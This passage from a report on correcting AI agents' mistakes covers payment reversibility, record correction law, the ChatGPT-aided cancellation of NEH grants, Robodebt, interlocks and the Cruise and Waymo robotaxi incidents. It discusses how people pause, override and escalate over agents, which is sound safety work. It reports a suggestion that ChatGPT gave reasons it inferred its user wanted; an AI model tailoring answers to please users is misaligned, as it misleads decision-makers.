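Escrow also cannot cover money that an agent has to spend before anyone can judge the result. If an agent trades currencies for a client, holding back its fee protects only the fee. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding an underwriter, a company that charges for taking on a defined risk and reimburses the client for agreed kinds of failure by the agent. The underwriter may require the agent's provider to put up collateral. Hua and colleagues tested the idea only in a simulation.

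### Final or reversible payment

Sellers have good reasons to want payments to be final. A supplier that knows it will keep the money can ship at once and needs no staff to contest disputes. In *Chargebacks*, a report sponsored by Mastercard, Apgar puts the value of debit and credit card transactions charged back to merchants in 2025 at $34 billion. Merchants should have returned some of that money, so not all of it is a cost of reversibility. But they also pay fees and lose goods. Some customers make false claims, and Suresh expects "my agent went rogue" to become a new excuse.

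Merchants also lose much of the evidence they use to contest disputes when an agent makes the purchase. An agent leaves no browsing history of a person comparing products, and its network address belongs to the company that runs it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that merchants without an accepted way to prove authorization will apply their existing fraud controls, which block agents. Strong rights to reverse an agent's purchases could then be of little use to buyers, because merchants would block those purchases in the first place.

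The argument for reversible payment is that people often find an agent's mistake only after it has paid. If the payment is final, the buyer bears the cost of the mistake and has to rely on the seller's goodwill or a lawsuit to get the money back. FBT Gibbons makes this point about stablecoins, where the risk may move entirely from banks and card companies to consumers. Final payment may therefore be cheaper partly because it leaves out the ability to reverse a payment, which card buyers pay for indirectly.

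Whether a payment should be reversible depends largely on its size. If an agent buys 10,000 pieces of data at one cent each and 2% are useless, the loss is $2, which is less than it would cost to dispute one purchase. For purchases this small, it makes sense to make payments final and set a spending limit. The limit is necessary because an agent stuck in a loop can make millions of small purchases.

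If a supplier offers a discount for making a large payment final, the buyer can weigh it against the risk of losing money to a mistake. Suppose the supplier offers 2% off the $48,000 invoice, or $960. If the company could recover every mistaken reversible payment and no mistaken final one, the discount would be worth taking only if fewer than about 1 payment in 50 was a mistake. If it could usually recover half of a mistaken final payment, the limit would be about 1 in 25. The company therefore needs to know its own error rate, which it should expect to be higher with a new supplier because it has no earlier invoices or account details to check against.

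## Correcting records and official decisions

A refund would return the company's $48,000 but leave the mistake in its records. The supplier's record would still show an approved invoice, and the cash forecast would still contain figures copied from it. When a record concerns a person, an error like this can lead to that person losing a job or a home.

Suppose a lender's AI agent matches incoming payments to loans. On March 3 it credits a payment to the wrong account and marks a borrower as late. The lender reports the late mark to a credit reporting company on March 5. On March 12 a landlord reads the borrower's credit report and rents an apartment to someone else. The lender finds the error on April 20.

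Changing "late" back to "on time" corrects only the lender's copy. The credit reporting company still has the false entry, the landlord still has the report, and another tenant has the apartment. The lender's record is also harder to understand, because it no longer explains why the lender sent the borrower a collection letter in March.

### Overwriting, deleting or adding a correction

| Method | What a later reader sees | Main risk |
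|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Only the new value | Nobody can tell what earlier decisions relied on |
| Deletion | Nothing | The error becomes hard to trace, and can return from a source that still has it |
| Dated correcting entry | The old value marked as wrong, the new value, and the date of the correction | The false statement stays on file, and someone may read it without the correction |

A dated correcting entry is usually best once anyone has acted on the record. The lender would keep the March 3 entry, mark it as an error found on April 20, and add that the borrower had paid on time. A database that stores two dates for each fact, as described earlier, keeps this history automatically. The same approach suits a mistaken medical diagnosis, because deleting it would make it hard to understand why a doctor prescribed drugs based on it.

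Overwriting is fine for a typing error in a draft that nobody has used. Deletion is better when an organization should never have held the information, or when keeping it would do more harm than losing the history. In other cases, the organization can show ordinary users only the corrected value and let auditors see the full history. Showing AI agents only the corrected value is also sensible, since an agent that retrieves one old entry from a long file may never see the correction.

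### Telling the people who hold copies

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that has to correct personal data must also pass the correction on. Article 16 lets a person require an organization to correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay and to complete incomplete data, for instance by adding a statement. The organization normally has a month to respond, and can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. While it checks disputed data, the person can ask it to restrict how the data are used, which effectively suspends their use.

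Article 19 then requires the organization to tell every recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also name those recipients. A company whose agent sends data to many services therefore needs a record of which data the agent sent to each one.

These articles cover only personal data, so they wouldn't help the parts supplier with an entry about its business. They also don't require a recipient to reconsider what it did with the false data. Article 22 lets people contest some decisions made entirely by automated means, but the landlord in the example read the report and decided for himself.

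The US Fair Credit Reporting Act sets out a more detailed process for credit reports. A landlord who refuses an applicant because of a report must say so and identify the company that supplied it. The applicant would learn from this notice that something was wrong, and can then dispute the entry.

1. **Notice to the source.** The credit reporting company must pass the dispute to the lender within five business days.
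2. **Investigation.** It must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. It can take up to 15 more if the borrower sends further relevant information during that time.
3. **Correction.** It must change or delete an entry that is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. If the lender finds that its report was wrong, it must also correct it with the other nationwide credit reporting companies it told.
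4. **Result.** The company must send the borrower the result within five business days of finishing. A borrower who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file.
5. **Notice to earlier readers.** If the borrower asks, the company must notify people the borrower names who received the report in the previous six months, or two years if they used it for employment.

A deleted error may come back with the lender's next batch of data. By law, the company can restore the entry only if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the company must tell the borrower within five business days of doing so.

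The two laws differ mainly in the last step. GDPR requires the organization to notify recipients without being asked, while under the American law the person must request the notice and name who should receive it. Someone who doesn't know about this right will have a corrected file, but the landlord will still believe the old report. Neither law gives applicants back an apartment they lost because of the error.

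### How the US government canceled 1,400 humanities grants

Official decisions are harder to correct because people arrange their work and income around them. In early April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth more than $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, books and public programs. Staff had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to end.

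ChatGPT answered questions in text and had no tools to end grants, so it was not acting as an AI agent. The case is still relevant because people based official decisions on its answers on a large scale, and a court then had to undo those decisions.

*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), written by the federal judge in New York who decided the case, describes who did what. The main participants were Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office under the president, and Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman.

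| Who or what | Part in the terminations |
|---|---|
| NEH staff | Rated grants awarded since January 2021 by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related topics |
| Fox | Searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and made a list called "Craziest Grants" |
| Fox | Gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related to DEI |
| ChatGPT | Answered yes or no, with a reason of less than 120 characters |
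| Fox | Copied the answers word for word into the lists used to select grants |
| McDonald | Asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no DEI component |
| Fox and Cavanaugh | Rejected his recommendation |
| Fox | Sent the notices, over a signature that McDonald had not typed |

Fox asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. He used it to review grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

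ChatGPT's answers were often poor. The output was yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It was also yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a program for veterans in West Texas. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have been supplying the reasons it inferred Fox wanted. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and such a broad question would have produced many yeses anyway.

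Better answers from the AI would not have saved all the grants. McMahon found that DOGE had also selected grants because the previous administration had awarded them. DOGE's lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived. Some of the canceled grants had no DEI label, and McMahon placed their recipients in a separate subclass of the lawsuit.

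The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported that McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". The classifications became the government's own once officials adopted them.

### A record that left out how the decision was made

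Much of this was missing from the official file. The notices carried McDonald's name, although he had told Fox in writing that the decision was DOGE's. McDonald also didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. When the plaintiffs sued, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision, none of which showed the selection criteria or mentioned AI. After the court ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

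Anyone correcting the decisions from the first file would have treated the terminations as an ordinary change of priorities by the agency's chairman. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that agencies keep a file on every AI system they use in a decision, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and version. The file would form part of the record that courts review. In a case like this one, it would also have to include the question put to the model, the text the model received and each answer it gave, because the faults lay in these as much as in the model.

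Even the date of the terminations varies between documents. One version of the notice took effect on April 1, Fox reported an effective date of April 2 for grants to organizations, and NEH now uses April 4.

### What the court ordered

In July 2025, McMahon issued a temporary order that suspended the terminations and stopped NEH from giving the money to anyone else. On May 7, 2026, she ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out.

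She declared that the terminations had no legal effect and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. The government must not act on them, divert the money because of them, or end the same grants again on the same or substantially similar unlawful grounds. It must also send every affected recipient written notice of the ruling, much as Article 19 requires for personal data.

The order did not require NEH to pay anyone immediately or decide whether any grantee had a contractual right to money. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that claims for contract damages generally belong in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims. NEH can still end a grant for a lawful reason specific to that grant.

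### What reinstatement has restored

Fox reported that 1,208 termination notices were delivered in one night. Restoring the grants is slower. Under the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), published on June 17, each recipient had to submit a form and answer any questions, then wait for a revised notice before drawing money. NEH warned that this could take several months because it had many awards to process and few staff.

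| Lost in April 2025 | What NEH offers |
|---|---|
| Unpaid grant money | The remaining balance, with nothing added for the interruption |
| Time to do the work | Three months to restart, plus an extension |
| Costs paid during the termination | Reimbursement, if the grant would have allowed them and no other federal source has paid |
| Staff who have left | Permission to propose replacements |

The extension depends on how much time the grant had left. A grant with four months or less gets seven months in total, and one with five to twelve months gets fifteen. A longer grant gets three months plus the length of the interruption. NEH's example for this last group adds 19 months to August 31, 2026, but gives the result as November 30, 2027, which is four months too early.

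Reimbursement helps recipients who could afford to continue without the grant, but a scholar who ran out of money and stopped work has no costs to claim. NEH can also refuse to reinstate a project that has changed too much or can no longer find qualified people, even though its staff may have left because of the termination.

The deadline for submitting the form without special permission was November 30, 2026. NEH may close the grants of recipients who didn't respond, using April 4, 2025, as the end date, so the termination the court voided would still determine when those grants ended. According to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Award Reinstatement Instructions*, awards that were pending or at the offer stage in April 2025 are not eligible for reinstatement.

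NEH cannot reverse some losses. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor, told the court that the terms of her $60,000 book grant required her to take a year's leave from her university. A new end date for the grant does not give her another year of leave. Lee Jasperse had been chosen for a historical society fellowship that depended on $30,000 from NEH, and he lost the fellowship when the money was withdrawn.

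Students lost opportunities too. Piedmont Exedra's *California colleges lost millions in humanities purge. Their projects might not recover* described trainee teachers in San Bernardino who had been ready to join the first group of a program due to start in fall 2025. Restoring the grant later cannot give those students the program in the year they needed it.

Canceling a grant can also stop other grants that depend on it. In a case separate from the New York one, California Humanities, a state council, suspended at least 110 open grants after losing its NEH funding. KQED, a California broadcaster, reported that NEH later rescinded the termination without explanation and that the council estimated about half its funding was available. The council's staff then had to get that money to the projects, some of which might have paused in the meantime.

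The New York ruling may not be final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the government appealed on July 6, 2026. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, told grantees to keep applying because the government must comply while the appeal proceeds. The plaintiffs asked for 15% of the restored money to be set aside for possible lawyers' fees. On August 5, McMahon ordered 2.5%, which would be $1,500 on an unpaid $60,000 grant.

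### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people, without using a language model. From 2015 to 2019, the government told people on welfare that they had been overpaid, based on a fixed calculation. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* explains that the scheme averaged income data from the tax office to work out what people should have received each fortnight. This produced false debts for people with irregular hours.

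Suppose a worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The year's income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would put the worker's earnings at A$1,000 instead of nothing for every fortnight on benefits, and the worker would be told to repay money.

The scheme's arithmetic was always correct, but it rested on the false assumption that people earn the same amount all year, so checking for software faults would have found nothing. A royal commission also found that officials pressed ahead despite knowing that the scheme was unlawful.

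Australia's robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people. The government has canceled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts. It also paid about A$112 million in 2022 under a first settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on June 23, 2026, as compensation for harm.

Canceling a debt can be as simple as setting a balance to zero, but compensation requires someone to assess the harm. Only eligible people who registered by May 15, 2026, can be paid under the new settlement. The lawyers running it expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended. Administering the settlement may cost up to A$60 million.

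Some of the harm could not be undone. The Independent reports that the scheme was linked to several suicides, and that Felicity Button, one of those affected, spoke of people who had lost relatives, divorced or gone bankrupt. A refund returns what someone paid on a false debt, but they may already have sold a car or missed rent to pay it.

### Voiding decisions or sending them back

When a US court finds that an agency made a decision unlawfully, it usually sets the decision aside and lets the agency decide again. Sometimes it leaves the decision in force while the agency corrects it. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed fees that the commission charged to companies it licensed. The court weighed how serious the flaw in the commission's decision was, and so how likely the commission was to reach the same result lawfully,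 and how much disruption setting the decision aside would cause. It left the fees in place, partly because the commission would otherwise have had to refund a whole year's fees and might have been unable to collect them again.

Both considerations favored voiding the grant terminations. A better explanation couldn't have given DOGE authority it didn't have, and most of the disruption came from leaving the terminations in force. McMahon also saw no need to examine each grant, because the label ChatGPT gave a project was an unlawful reason to end its grant even if the label was correct.

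Robodebt was similar in this respect. Some people may have been overpaid, but the government couldn't identify them from averaged income. The fair course was to cancel the debts and make the government prove any real ones with actual fortnightly earnings.

Mass reversal is harder to justify when the same faulty process also helped people. Suppose a housing agency's software misreads income on 8,000 applications, so the agency approves some families who don't qualify and refuses some who do. If a court voids all the decisions, families who did nothing wrong could lose homes they have already moved into, but if it leaves them in force during a review, the wrongly refused families keep waiting.

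A court or agency can void the refusals at once and leave the approvals in place until someone has checked each one, without demanding repayment from families who gave accurate information. This works well when the benefit is money. But when there is a fixed number of apartments, letting an unqualified family keep one denies it to a qualified family, and someone has to choose between them.

The temporary order in July 2025 prevented that choice from arising in the grants case. If NEH had spent the next ten months awarding the money to new projects, the May 2026 ruling would have left two groups of scholars with competing claims to it, each relying on an official letter.

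## Stopping and repairing physical effects

When an agent has moved liquid, metal or a vehicle, the effect can't be undone with a new document, the way a letter can reinstate a grant or an entry can correct an account. Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant starts a pump because a record wrongly shows that the receiving tank is empty, and liquid overflows onto the floor. Closing the valve stops the flow but doesn't recover the spill. If an agent cuts the power to an aluminum smelter for several hours, the molten metal hardens in its cells, and restoring the power doesn't repair the cells.

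*Reversing a command* means sending the opposite instruction. *Reaching a safe state* means putting the equipment in a condition where it does no further harm, which may take a different instruction. *Repairing damage* means dealing with harm that has already happened, and usually takes people, parts and time.

| Agent's mistake | Opposite command | Safe state | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps liquid into a full tank | Close the valve | Pump off, drains shut | Clean up the spill |
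| Cuts power to a smelter | Switch the power on | Metal kept molten | Dig out hardened metal and rebuild the cells |
| Sends robots to the dock with pallets nobody should ship | Send the robots back | Robots stopped, loads lowered, exits clear | Reshelve the goods and replace any that broke |

In the invoice example, the warehouse must enter the safe state at 10:07, but the decision about whether to put the pallets back on the shelves can wait until someone has spoken to the supplier.

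### How much happens before the stop works

The unwanted effect can't exceed its highest rate multiplied by the total delay:

$$E \leq r_{\max}\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{deliver}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

The three delays are the time it takes to detect the change, to deliver the stop signal and for the equipment to respond. Suppose a pump moves 50 liters a second, and detection takes 25 seconds, delivery 5 and response 10. The pump can spill up to 2,000 liters in those 40 seconds. The table shows how different adjustments would affect the spill.

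| Change | Total delay | Largest spill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 seconds | 2,000 liters |
| Halve the delivery time | 37.5 seconds | 1,875 liters |
| Detect the overflow in 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 1,000 liters |
| Limit the pump to 10 liters a second for its first minute | 40 seconds | 400 liters |
| Wait two minutes for a person to approve the stop | 160 seconds | 8,000 liters |

The real spill may be smaller because the pump slows down before it stops. If the flow falls steadily to zero over the last 10 seconds, 1,750 liters escape. But the spill includes everything pumped after the flow becomes unwanted, even before anyone notices. A cached token check can leave a withdrawn permission usable for 5.5 minutes. If the pump also kept running for that long, it would move another 16,500 liters.

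Harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the volume spilled. If a basin around the tank holds 1,500 liters, it contains the first 30 seconds of overflow, which only has to be cleaned up, but the next 10 seconds of overflow may pollute a river. The *process safety time* is the time between a fault and the harm it would cause. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, a protective system has to finish its work within that time. In this example it has 30 seconds, so a system that takes 40 is too slow.

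Making the equipment stop faster has its own risk. When a valve closes suddenly, the moving liquid has to stop too, and the pressure in the pipe rises by

$$\Delta p = \rho\,c\,\Delta v$$

where $\rho$ is the liquid's density, $c$ the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and $\Delta v$ the drop in flow speed. For water moving at 2 meters a second in a steel pipe, with $c$ at about 1,200 meters a second, the rise is 2.4 megapascals, or about 24 times atmospheric pressure. That can burst a weak pipe, so an operator may have to accept a slower stop and shorten the detection time instead.

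### Interlocks, overrides and small steps

An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the agent commands. In the tank example, a float switch could cut the pump's power when the liquid reaches a set height. Unlike a fence, which checks permission, the switch responds to the actual liquid level, so it would have stopped the pump even though the agent had a valid grant and every record showed an empty tank.

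The interlock needs its own sensor, its own logic and its own way to cut the power. If it relied on the record that misled the agent, it would fail at the same moment. The agent also shouldn't have credentials to change the height at which the switch acts.

IEC 61508, the general standard for such safety functions, grades them by reliability on four levels. To reach the lowest level, a function that is rarely called on must fail less than once in 10 demands. The limits for the next three levels are once in 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If the agent tried to overfill the tank five times a year and the interlock failed once in 100 attempts, the plant could expect a spill about every 20 years. This estimate holds only if whatever misleads the agent doesn't also disable the interlock.

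A manual override lets a person take control without going through the agent. The best-known kind is the emergency stop button. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows the button either to cut power immediately or to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cut power. Cutting power immediately could make a warehouse robot drop a pallet it is holding in the air, if it has no brake to hold the load. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The agent shouldn't simply resume its plan either, because the pallet may be halfway between two places when the agent's log can only record it as being at one or the other.

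Acting in stages limits the damage an agent can do before anyone intervenes. The agent can run a pump slowly for a minute, check that the tank level has changed as expected, and only then raise the flow. The pump can also be set to stop 20 seconds after each command unless the agent renews it. If the network fails, a pump with a maximum flow of 50 liters per second will stop without a signal, after moving at most 1,000 liters since the last renewal.

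### Equipment that has to keep running

Letting a command expire is sensible for a conveyor belt, which is usually safe when stopped, but dangerous for a reactor's cooling pump or a patient's ventilator. When an agent loses permission to control this kind of equipment, something else has to take over. The operator should start a simpler controller or alert a trained person, check that the replacement is working, and then cut off the agent. If the connection fails, the cooling pump should keep running at a preset speed.

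A moving car also needs continuous control. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car that crashed in October 2021. Its software flagged its location as wrong because of small rounding errors, and the driving system shut itself down. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

California now requires manufacturers to explain how their cars reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for a safe state. They must also describe how a car with no driver comes to a controlled stop if it can't reach that condition.

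### Official guidance on AI in industrial equipment

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers *operational technology*, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they can be unreliable and invent plausible but false information.

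Its other recommendations also apply to the tank example. It advises plant operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or to people. They should also prefer designs that send data out to the AI system over designs that give the system permanent access to the control network. Staff need to keep their manual skills so that they can run the plant after an override.

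Involving a person works better before an action than during one. An operator can check a tank before a pump starts filling it, but may need more than 30 seconds to notice an overflow, understand it and respond. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. An operator's approval therefore can't replace a float switch that stops the pump automatically.

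The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limits on delay. CISA also notes that international AI standards are mostly written for office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires.

According to the guidance, the models used near the equipment in late 2025 were typically predictive, while language models were typically used in business networks. The guidance lists established and potential uses together without counting them, so it doesn't show how often models directly control power grids, factories or warehouses, or how often that control has gone wrong.

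Driverless cars provide better evidence because their operators have to report failures to regulators. In these cars, a model chooses physical actions that someone else may need to stop, although it isn't a chat model calling tools.

### How California halted Cruise

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, traveling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

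Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the car pulled over because its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, after which leaving traffic is often the right response. With a person under the car, the safe response was to stay still. A preset safety response can therefore cause harm if the system misclassifies what has happened.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. In its order on driverless testing, the DMV wrote that the video Cruise had shown it on October 3 ended when the car first stopped (California DMV, 2023). The department learned from another agency that the car had then moved again, and it received the full footage on October 13. Meanwhile, cars with the same software kept driving. The total delay was 22 days, most of it spent finding out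 what had happened and deciding what to do.

The order required Cruise to stop driverless testing on public roads but had no technical connection to the cars. It allowed police to impound any car that continued, and it stayed in force even if Cruise requested a hearing. On the same day, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless deployment permit but left in place its permit for testing with a safety driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26.

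The department had first tried a smaller step in August 2023, when it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck. The California State Assembly notes that the reduction had to be voluntary, because the department's only formal options were to suspend or revoke the permit. Since April 2026 the department has also been able to restrict where and when a company's cars operate and how many it runs.

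### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

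At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, and cars stood at intersections waiting for replies. Such a queue can build quickly. In a hypothetical case where 60 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 40, 200 are waiting after ten minutes, and the newest will wait another five. The waiting cars together block the streets, even though each is behaving cautiously.

Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or return them to its depots. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The car eventually continued by itself in over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it in the others. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it doesn't measure the effect of the dark signals alone.

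Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not clear the roads. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for the city, cites 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

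Emergency dispatchers often struggled to get a stop request through. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. At 5:32 p.m. during one fire, the city messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car then blocked the street, and at 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher was still waiting for someone to answer. The SFMTA cautions that its records can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unreported.

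Stanford CIS, a research center on technology and law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. An operator that can stop each car separately may still be unable to clear a street.

To keep confirmation requests from piling up, Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals surge, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The second change means humans check fewer of the cars' decisions, which is reasonable only if the cars handle dark signals as well as Waymo believes.

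State rules adopted in April 2026 deal with the slow replies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a 30-second limit for responding to emergency crews and a requirement to give them access to a manual override. Local officials can also declare a closed zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. A car trapped behind other vehicles may be unable to leave, so crews also need the override. Some of the rules take effect in phases.

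### What a software recall can correct

In US vehicle safety law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal process for fixing a safety defect. For a robotaxi, the fix is often a software update, and the cars may stay in service. Waymo owns its cars, so it can update the whole fleet without waiting for individual owners. Three of its recalls show how far along a fix may be when the company reports a defect.

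| Recall | Defect | Remedy when Waymo reported it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its lights or stop arm were still active | Update already on all affected cars |
| May 2026 | On faster roads, cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane | Interim remedy on all affected cars |
| June 2026 | Cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed | Permanent fix still in development; restrictions on freeway driving |

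The details come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and from a notice by NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator (2026).

A completed recall doesn't prove that the defect is gone. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school bus update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reported that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected car. NHTSA hasn't yet established whether the update failed or the later incidents had another cause.

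The construction zone problem also continued. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11, 2026, after three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state acted because such incidents had recurred despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo then filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered 4,488 cars and addressed two faults, entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

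Rare faults are hard to rule out. Suppose a car wrongly passes one school bus in every 10,000 it meets. If an update changed nothing, the fleet would still have about a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of meeting 30,000 buses without a violation. The fleet needs roughly that many clean encounters before the company can be reasonably confident that the update helped at all. Simulation is faster and puts no children at risk, but it tests only the situations that engineers think to include. Until there is enough evidence, keeping the cars away from school buses is safer than relying on the update, although it also withdraws a service that people use.

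An update also can't fix problems outside the car, such as an understaffed hotline, or undo harm that has already happened. Cruise reported that its new software would have kept the robotaxi still on October 2. The update could prevent a similar injury, but the pedestrian still needed medical care. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver in California, so the fix was never tried in driverless service there.

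## Who decides, who must be told and who pays

A recovery program can send cancellations and request refunds without help, but it can't judge whether a supplier is right to refuse a refund or which of two families should keep an apartment. A company therefore has to decide in advance when the program must stop and whom it should ask.

### When a person should take over

The table lists five situations that require a person. For each, it gives an example from the duplicate invoice case and what the program can safely do while it waits.

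| Situation | Invoice example | While waiting |
|---|---|---|
| An effect or its repair is irreversible | The next step would permanently delete the supplier's record | Leave the record in place |
| The outcome is unknown | The refund request gets no reply | Look for the refund without requesting another |
| A compensation has failed | The warehouse's software refuses to cancel | Hold the steps that depend on it |
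| Later legitimate work is in the way | A colleague has since added new bank details to the supplier's record | Keep both versions |
| Authoritative sources disagree | The company's accounts show one order and the supplier's show two | Hold further payments and deliveries |

When sources disagree, software can easily go wrong by trusting the newest record. The manager can settle whether the approval is in force, but not whether the company owes the money. That depends on the contract and the deliveries, and a court has the final say.

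The program can also do more than stop the agent or let it continue. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to interrupt an agent: pause, escalate, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll it back. After the duplicate invoice, the company could stop the agent from paying this supplier and let it keep paying the others. Tallam has tested the core of the design but not a full system with live agents.

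### From an automatic pause to a court

The time available for a decision depends on when the next irreversible effect will occur and how long it takes to prevent. If the truck is due to leave at 10:30 and the warehouse needs five minutes to hold it, someone has to decide by 10:25. The table gives one possible escalation path.

| Step | What it can do | Evidence needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
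| Automatic pause | Hold unsent actions and ask the warehouse to wait | A withdrawn approval or a credible report of a false fact | Within seconds |
| Operator on duty | Call the warehouse, and extend or lift the pause | Each action, the stage it has reached and the next time limit | 10:15 |
| System owner, the manager responsible for the agent | Cancel the order, accept a loss or authorize cleanup | Both invoices, the delivery records and the cost of each option | 10:25 |
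| Bank or supplier | Stop or return the payment | The payment reference, proof of the mistake and proof that the caller may act for the company | Before the bank accepts the payment order, if it hasn't yet; otherwise as soon as possible |
| Regulator or court | Order a halt, a correction or repayment | Complete records, including those that hurt the company's case | Set by law or by the court |

The operator can call the bank while the owner is still deciding, because waiting for each step to finish could leave the bank no time to act. If the operator hasn't answered by 10:15, the request should go to the owner automatically, with ten minutes left.

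IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This is a good rule for a new payment, but it can do harm when applied to a recovery step, because denying permission to hold the truck would let it leave. The company should choose a default for each kind of step, and a short hold is usually better when someone can lift it later.

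### When the change itself is disputed

Suppose the supplier replies that the invoice is for a second order, which it billed under the old number by mistake. If the supplier is right, the company owes the $48,000 and needs the goods. The company can hold the truck until someone checks, cancel the shipment at once, or let the truck leave.

The following costs are invented. Unloading the truck costs $400, and holding it costs $500 a day. Canceling a valid order would interrupt production and cost $5,000. Bringing back goods that the company never ordered would cost $4,000.

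| Response | The change stands: the invoice is a duplicate | The change falls: the invoice is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend for one day, then act on the answer | $900 | $500 |
| Reverse at once | $400 | $5,000 |
| Wait and let the truck leave | $4,000 | $0 |

If $p$ is the chance that the invoice is a duplicate, the expected costs are

$$
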